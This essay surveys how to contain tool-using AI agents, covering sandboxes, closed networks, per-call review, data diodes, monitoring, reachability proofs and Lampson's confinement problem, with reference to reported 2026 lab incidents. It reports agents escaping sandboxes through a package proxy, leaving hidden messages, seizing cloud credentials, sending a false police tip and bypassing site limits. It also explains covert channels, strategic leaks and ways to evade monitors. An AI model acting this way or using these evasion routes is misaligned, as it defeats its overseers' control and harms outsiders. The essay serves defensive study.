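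Separate storage also prevents some useful collaboration. Agents on the same job can still work together if they have an official tool for talking to each other, like the one OpenAI gives some agents it trains to divide up a job. Agents on different jobs would still have no common place to write.

### Putting the target inside

An operator can put the agent and the test target in the same closed network, with no connections to anything else. Even if the agent takes over the target completely, it gains no access beyond the target.

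A closed network also protects outsiders from mistakes in the test itself. Irregular's invented company shared its name with a real domain, but in a closed network that name could have led only to the simulated company or to nothing.

All of this assumes that the network is closed, which Irregular got wrong. Anthropic now asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model should stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends running this test inside a second sandbox and repeating it many times, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a rare escape could otherwise go unnoticed until the evaluation itself.

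A closed target takes a lot of work to make realistic. A real company's systems depend on payment services, email providers and suppliers, and testers have to simulate each one or leave it out. If the simulation is unconvincing, the model may recognise it and behave differently. Testers also cannot use this design to examine a service that only its owner can run.

### Checking each call

None of the designs so far helps when an agent misuses a tool it is allowed to use, as the finance agent did when it paid a stranger's invoice. Authorising each consequential call addresses this, and Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate showed that simple fixed rules can block many bad calls. But the operator must know in advance what a proper call looks like and must keep the check out of the agent's control.

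When work is hard to describe with fixed rules, a second model can review the agent's tool calls. Codex has such a mode for calls that need elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it was tested on.

However, a reviewer may not be able to tell what a package proxy will do with an ordinary-looking request. Review works best when the effect is visible in the call, as with the amount and recipient of a payment. It also slows the agent and sometimes blocks legitimate work, so operators will be tempted to exempt calls that seem routine.

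### One-way hardware links

A data diode lets data pass between two networks in one direction only. A common design has a light source on one side and a light detector on the other, with no equipment to send anything back. An attacker who takes over the computers at either end cannot reverse it, so it is more reliable than a firewall rule that an administrator could change. Keirstead told The Stack that putting sandboxes behind a diode is standard practice in high-security tests.

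The protection a one-way link provides depends on its direction. An inward link lets staff deliver packages but prevents the agent from sending anything back through it. An outward link lets staff collect logs, but the agent could put harmful data into those logs and influence the system that reads them, as in Bishop and Snyder's rule about pushes.

An inward diode would have blocked the proxy's route to the internet, since a web request has to go out before a reply can come back. But normal download programs also need two-way connections, so staff must choose the files and push them in. The sender can't get confirmation that a file arrived intact.

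Diodes are harder to use with AI agents because the model usually runs outside the sandbox. It has to send commands in and receive the results, so a diode between the two would stop the agent from working. The operator would have to move the computers that run the model inside the closed area, which may be feasible for a national laboratory but would be expensive for a company that rents shared machines. Any ordinary cable or management connection that bypassed the diode would also defeat it. The changes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August do not include diodes.

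### OpenAI's new architecture

OpenAI prohibits direct or transitive internet access for high-risk work. The technical report describes two separate layers of network isolation that enforce this rule, one at the sandbox and the other in the wider computing cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact, so that none of them is an easier way around the boundary.

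Two layers of containment help a great deal if they fail independently. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a test, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. But if one administrator account can change both layers, an agent could defeat both by stealing that account, and the real chance may be much closer to 1 in 100.

In July, agents that had gained control of a research cluster also obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and used them to create public entry points, which may have exposed a small part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. The new controls are therefore supposed to stop both agents and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. OpenAI also plans to use its models to test those boundaries continually, because several harmless-looking changes over a few days can open an unintended gap.

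OpenAI still uses deputies. High-risk work can use a cached internet service for specific needs, and other research may use the service to fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. If the high-risk version serves only stored pages, it is close to the read-only store. If it can fetch pages on request, OpenAI still relies on a program to block the wrong requests, though now with more protection around it.

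### What the changes cost OpenAI

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research".

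OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many training and evaluation jobs for its upcoming Astra model were waiting to move to more secure environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* calls the hold on the largest run the clearest immediate sign of how seriously the company took the change.

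Not all of this delay came from closing indirect routes. OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it wanted more evidence of alignment before it trained larger models. Some of the delay came from rebuilding a research environment that many people were already using. An operator that starts with a read-only package store would avoid much of that rebuilding.

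Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it monitors. The figure varies widely between kinds of work.

### Anthropic's suspension of live access

Anthropic began tightening its own network in April. It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity and retired some shared services. It also reassigned about 150 product engineers to help with security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic admits that this work failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations.

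After the July incidents became known, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures mostly covered hacking tests and training, but the agent that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police had been doing ordinary browsing tasks.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic went further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents submissions to the police website more reliably than a rule against submitting forms, because the agent can't contact the site at all.

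The suspension makes it harder to test the browsing agents that Anthropic sells. Testers can save copies of web pages, but a saved page does not process an order or answer a form unless someone builds a simulation behind it. Real sites also change and break in ways a test designer may not think of. Anthropic's customers will still send agents to live sites, so some mistakes may now appear first in customers' work instead of in a test. Anthropic can study those mistakes on copies once it knows about them, and strangers who never agreed to take part in its tests are better off.

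### Why monitoring does not close a route

All three organisations have also expanded their monitoring. OpenAI's new system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

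A response within an hour would have made a large difference in July, when the attack on Hugging Face lasted for days. But it would come too late to stop an agent from making a payment or publishing a password, which takes a few seconds. OpenAI is working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

Anthropic has a faster version for its own tests, in which a classifier checks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the sandbox. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent harm as well as limit it, but only when the classifier detects the attempt.

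Suppose 1,000 agents try to get out one after another, and a monitor has a 99% chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others. If it stops only the agents it catches, about 10 attempts will get past it. If staff stop the whole evaluation after the first catch, the chance that any attempt gets past is 1%, because the monitor would have to miss the first one. Fast shutdown of a whole class of tests, which OpenAI is building, may therefore help more than a slightly better detector.

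That calculation assumes that people act on the alert immediately, but on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue. Frequent false alarms would make such decisions more likely, since every shutdown interrupts legitimate research. The 27 June alert also shows that Keirstead was wrong to think there was no monitoring at all, although the monitoring did not cover the models' reasoning.

The package proxy is one of the easier components to monitor because, as GitLab points out, its normal traffic is monotonous, with short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. A long-lived connection, a large outbound transfer, or a series of requests for nonexistent packages would stand out, but an agent that imitated ordinary downloads would be harder to notice.

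Monitoring during training can also make later monitoring less reliable. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the bad behaviour. Anthropic modified its classifier for training environments to avoid giving the model that incentive. Removing the network connection avoids this problem, because an agent that hides its attempts from a monitor still has no connection to use.

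## What can containment of a tool-using agent guarantee?

Removing a connection gives an operator a guarantee that holds however the agent behaves. Its value depends on what the operator means by containment, which can range from a working egress filter to a promise that nobody outside will be harmed. The table lists five possible guarantees, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | How to check it | What would void it |
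|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens no direct connection to an unlisted address | The filter covers every program the agent can run, and the agent cannot change it | Read the rules and try to reach unlisted addresses | The agent takes control of the filter, or some traffic bypasses it |
| No network path leads out through any system the agent can reach | The network map is complete and current | Analyse the configuration of every reachable system | A new or unrecorded connection |
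| Permitted systems perform only specified operations | Their software has no exploitable flaw, and the specification allows nothing harmful | Test and review the software, or prove properties of it | An unknown flaw, or a harmful operation that the specification allows |
| No confidential information leaves | The operator has found every channel, including unintended ones | List the channels, then close each one or limit its capacity | A channel nobody thought of |
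| No harmful outside effect occurs | Everyone who acts on the agent's output does so safely | No complete check exists | A person or program acts on a harmful output |

Closing the network and checking the software can each make up for the lack of the other. Keeping data secret is a separate guarantee from preventing damage, because an agent could delete a customer's database without revealing its contents.

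Most operators can keep an agent from opening direct connections. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked them in July even after an agent had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox. The virtual machine is a weaker boundary. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which warns that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". A filter that runs on the same machine as the sandbox may therefore fail along with the sandbox.

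Traffic that operators don't think of as a connection can also get past a filter. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused some training in September after an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up host names, to reach a remote chatbot. Many sandboxes need a lookup service, which generally forwards queries it cannot answer. This makes the service a deputy, though operators may overlook it when listing deputies.

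Specifying what permitted systems may do is harder, because it involves more than listing which systems the agent can call. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent that handled gym reservations. Its permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying every action to the person it is for, the operation, the resource and the conditions that apply. A service that checked all of this would satisfy the guarantee only if its software had no flaw that let a caller skip the check.

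### What a reachability proof covers

Operators of cloud networks can prove some of these guarantees mathematically. Most of a cloud network is configuration that software can read, so a program can analyse it without sending traffic. *Network Services Anomalies in NFV* (2022), a survey of such methods, treats reachability as which packets two hosts can exchange.

AWS's tool, Tiros, starts with logical rules for how AWS's network components behave, such as the order in which a firewall applies its rules. It adds a snapshot of one customer's network, including its machines, routes and firewall settings. It then turns a question, such as whether anyone on the internet can log in to a given machine, into a formula for an automatic solver. According to *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, AWS customers can use the same model through VPC Reachability Analyzer. Microsoft has a comparable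 tool, SecGuru, for its own cloud.

The alternative is to send test packets and see where they go. The survey describes a tool that works out the smallest set of packets needed to exercise every forwarding rule. This can reveal faulty equipment, which a model of the configuration would miss. But testing every packet is impossible. Counting only the source and destination addresses (32 bits each) and the port numbers (16 bits each), there are

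2^96 ≈ 8 × 10^28

combinations, and at a billion packets per second they would take about 2.5 trillion years. A solver can rule out all of them at once, because it reasons about the rules instead of trying each packet.

A reachability proof is also fast enough that an operator could repeat it after every change. On 10,000 network snapshots from December 2018, the faster of two solvers in Tiros never needed more than 2.6 seconds. *AutoNet* (2024) both checks and enforces a reachability policy, in under 10 seconds even for large cloud deployments.

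Suppose an operator uses such a tool to check whether a packet from the agent can reach the internet on the network from the earlier worked example. The tool correctly reports that it can't, because only the package proxy's own packets go out. The tool can establish that the proxy may contact the internet, but not whether a request from the agent will cause it to do so.

An analyst can partly fix this by adding rules about intermediaries. Tiros already has one for SSH, a common way to log in to another machine. Under that rule, one machine can tunnel to another if it can log in directly or through a chain of other machines. A similar rule could specify that every permitted system opens any connection it can for any caller. The solver would then calculate the worst-case bound that the worked example found by hand. If nothing outside appears in the result, no flaw in the proxy's software can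 create a network path that the rules forbid. This is probably the most useful guarantee network analysis can offer for containment.

The answer is only as accurate as the model of the system. *One Click Formal Methods* (2019) lists the difficulty of finding a suitable model as one of the main obstacles to proving anything about a system. Cloud networks are unusually easy to model because the provider already has a precise record of the configuration, whereas an old office network may have cables and accounts that nobody has written down. Even in the cloud, the record covers only the customer's own network, so it does not show what a package registry or a supplier's server can contact.

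A proof also applies to only one snapshot, so it would have gone out of date in July, when OpenAI's agents created new public entry points.

### Lampson's bill

Even an otherwise sealed network has to release some output, because an agent is useless if nobody receives its results. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, examined how a program could misuse such output.

A customer runs a service program on confidential data but does not trust the program's owner, who might have written it to send the data back. The customer can stop the program from writing to the owner's files or sending the owner messages. But the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can hide information in the amount.

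Suppose the bill can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. The choice of amount then carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A nine-digit identity number contains about 30 bits, so the program needs three bills to send it. If the customer accepts only four fixed prices, each bill carries only 2 bits, and the program needs 15 bills.

Lampson would close this channel completely by letting the customer calculate the bill from a published price list, a method he calls masking. The owner can accept the amount or refuse the job, but no longer sees anything that the program controls.

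The bill is a legitimate channel, since its purpose is to tell the owner something. Lampson also describes storage channels, such as a file that the program writes and the owner collects later, and covert channels, which were not meant for communication. For example, a program could vary how hard it works, and another program on the same computer could read the message from the resulting slowdowns. The message board that OpenAI's agents built on the package proxy was a storage channel.

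Lampson proposes two rules for confinement. The first, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is sufficient but "quite impractical", because it must also forbid routine requests to the operating system, which can leak information. The second rule, transitivity, is more practical. If a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too.

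Lampson's transitivity rule requires an AI agent's operator either to trust the package proxy or to confine it as strictly as the agent. Lampson counts a program as trusted if it is believed not to leak the data itself or help a confined program that calls it to do so. A package proxy that works as designed could fail this test, because it sends requests to the internet for its callers. OpenAI's August 2026 ban on "transitive" internet access for high-risk work is close to Lampson's rule.

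Lampson's six examples covered all the kinds of channel he could think of, but he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in a system "of even moderate complexity". For channels that are impractical to close, he suggested limiting their capacity, if the customer will accept some leakage. Anyone who uses this method needs to know how much harm a small leak can do.

### When one bit is enough

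Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a limit on leaked information need not limit harm. He distinguishes an information-theoretic guarantee, which bounds how many bits the owner can recover, from a harm-theoretic one, which bounds the worst damage to the customer. Deriving the second bound from the first requires assuming that the sender will not use its few bits to reveal the most damaging fact.

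That assumption is easier to defend for an ordinary program than for a capable agent, which can read a file, work out which fact in it would do the most damage, and send only that. The agent and its collaborator don't need to have agreed on a code in advance. If both would pick the same fact as the one worth knowing, the agent can send just a yes or no.

A one-megabyte medical file contains about 8 million bits. Leaking a single bit could still do much of the damage of publishing the whole file if that bit reveals whether the patient has a particular disease.

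According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leakage still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The two parties lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to convey the fact. For a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability p, it is

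H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether a patient has a disease gives 1 bit of information if half of patients have it, but only about 0.08 bits if 1 in 100 do, because the answer is nearly always no. To satisfy the capacity condition, the operator would have to limit the channel to less than about 0.08 bits per patient, which would nearly eliminate it.

The condition is much easier to meet for a secret encryption key of 256 random bits. If 10 bits leak, a thief still has 2^246 possibilities to try, far too many for any computer. So the classical method works when a secret is long and a small part of it is useless. But the limit has to apply to the total leak as well as the rate, because a channel that carries one bit per minute could send the whole key in a little over four hours.

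The argument is sound, but the problem is less specific to AI than Schroeder de Witt suggests. He says that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to a random fragment of a record, but the owner of Lampson's service could have written it to send the credit score. Schroeder de Witt accepts that any argument about confinement contains the hidden assumption. An agent differs from an ordinary program in that nobody has to choose the damaging fact beforehand, and the agent can choose a different one for every file.

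He also concedes that earlier researchers had measured leaks by their value to an attacker, and presents his note as a new reading of confinement, not a new theory of communication. The evidence for his argument is uneven. Experiments have found that language models often settle on the same obvious choice without discussion and can learn simple hidden codes, but the evidence that they can build secure covert channels in realistic settings is preliminary. The July incident does not test his argument, because OpenAI's agents left each other openly readable messages.

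A leaked bit also does no harm until somebody uses it. For example, a collaborator who learns of a patient's diagnosis can refuse the patient a job only if the collaborator has one to offer. An operator can therefore limit the damage by limiting what the recipient can do, even when the channel stays open. Schroeder de Witt similarly concludes that designers may have to bound harm even where they cannot guarantee confinement.

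He expects this to become more important as models improve. More capable monitors would help defenders find and narrow channels, but agents would also get better at using the channels that remained. Agents might also learn to authenticate their messages to each other, so that an investigator could no longer pose as one of them to check for a hidden channel.

### Is strict isolation still dependable?

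Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, is an outsider to AI safety and says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He blames OpenAI for some ordinary security mistakes. For example, when it rebuilt the proxy in July, it didn't fix a flaw in the server's Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

Green's more general concern is that agents in separate sandboxes can influence each other through a shared service, as OpenAI's agents did through its package cache. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green suggests imagining email, Slack or shared documents in place of the cache, and people's personal agents in place of the training runs. The result has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next).

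OpenAI has shown that instructions which copy themselves from agent to agent are possible, though Green had not seen any in the wild. Whether they would spread depends on how many agents obey them. Suppose each affected agent writes to 100 others. If 0.5% of them follow the instructions and pass them on, each affected agent leads to only 0.5 more on average, and the outbreak dies out. If 1.5% do, each leads to 1.5 more, and the tenth round alone affects about

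1.5^10 ≈ 58 agents

for every one in the first. Better training could therefore stop a worm without making any agent completely reliable, if it kept the average below one. A mixture of different models might help as well. Nearly all the agents on OpenAI's message board ran on the same model, so instructions that worked on one would probably have worked on many others.

Many security practitioners think ordinary precautions would have been enough. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped the same way, and that the escape surprises only people who assume OpenAI had better sandboxes. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they do not consider AI agent security a solved problem, and argue that these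 methods will keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in them.

Some engineers still have considerable confidence in isolation. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, sums up his view in his title, *Agent Safety is a Box*. Borenstein, in *Building a Sandbox for AI Agents in YOLO Mode*, writes that an agent in a box is not a threat on its own because "nothing gets in or out". Holloran (2026) argues in *Sandboxing Coding Agents* that approval prompts will not contain a coding agent, but that file and network isolation will if the operator also keeps secrets out of the sandbox. He cautions, however, that an allowlist is itself a channel.

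Johann Rehberger's research supports isolating agents rather than relying on software that judges each action. Willison reports that Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger concluded that people should run unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted outgoing traffic and no access to credentials.

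For a narrow task, an operator can follow this advice almost completely. Willison has looked into running small data-conversion programs with no network access and access only to designated files. Such a job needs neither a package proxy nor a mailbox, so an attacker has no deputy to confuse, and a worm can arrive only in the files. Isolation is dependable here if the sandbox software is secure.

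The range of such tasks is limited. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a proposal to confine an advanced AI to science and give it as little information about people as possible. One participant objects that such an AI would be much less useful than one with access to the rest of human knowledge. Companies have instead been giving their agents more access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access had become routine.

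Green and the advocates of isolation are partly discussing different agents. A strict sandbox removes access to the email, chat and shared documents that Green's worm needs, but most people want a personal agent to use these.

### When somebody acts on the answer

Containment cannot block everything going into and out of a useful agent. The operator must at least give it a task and collect the result, and whoever uses that result has access the agent lacks.

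A contained agent may still affect systems outside its sandbox by writing a file that another program runs. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes research by Pillar Security in which a coding agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file in its workspace that a trusted program outside later ran. Even a correct proof that no packet could leave the sandbox would not have prevented this.

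Software that an agent writes on purpose has the same effect when people install it. Nesbitt's *Package Manager Sandboxing* (2026) explains how Homebrew, a program that installs other software, confines parts of the installation. The finished application then runs with the user's own privileges, so Homebrew's release notes warn that sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run".

An answer can be much shorter than a program and still cause harm. Suppose an isolated agent reviews 1,000 proposed payments and may answer only "approve" or "reject". Its answers carry at most 1,000 bits in total, and it cannot contact anyone. If the payment system accepts each answer without a further check, the agent can still approve every fraudulent request. A ceiling of $500 per payment would limit the total loss to

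1,000 × $500 = $500,000

A tighter limit on the agent's output could not do this, because the agent is already limited to one bit per payment, the minimum the job requires. The ceiling works because it restricts the payment system, which is the deputy here.

Hiding credentials from the agent has a similar limitation. Willison's recent sandboxes include a proxy that can add a real credential to a request, so the agent never receives the credential and can't leak it. But the agent can still misuse the account by sending harmful requests through the proxy. To prevent that, the operator has to restrict what the account can do.

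In 1973, Lampson noted that a service might harm its customer by leaking data or by failing to do what it promised. He set the second problem aside, saying it had no general technical solution "short of program certification". The customer would at least have the wrong output as evidence. That evidence is some help when a calculation is wrong, but less when the first sign of a mistake is a missing payment.

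For some tasks, other software can check the answer without trusting the agent. If an agent sorts a list of names, a short program can confirm that the list is in order and contains exactly the original names. A proof checker can do the same for a mathematical proof written in a formal language. The program that opens the answer must also be secure. Hugging Face's servers were only processing a dataset when the dataset made them disclose credentials. A plain list of names is safer to open than a complicated file format.

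Useful answers are usually harder to check. A program can confirm that a report has the right headings, but not that its recommendation to change suppliers is honest. A person can review the report, but a busy reviewer may miss a subtle error, and someone who could spot every error might not have needed the agent.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called for systems with "limits we can test, and actions we can always contain" (Sabin 2026, *Forget the sandbox*). Operators can test many limits, including network rules and payment ceilings. Containing every action is harder because some, such as publishing a password, cannot be undone, so the operator has to stop them before they happen.
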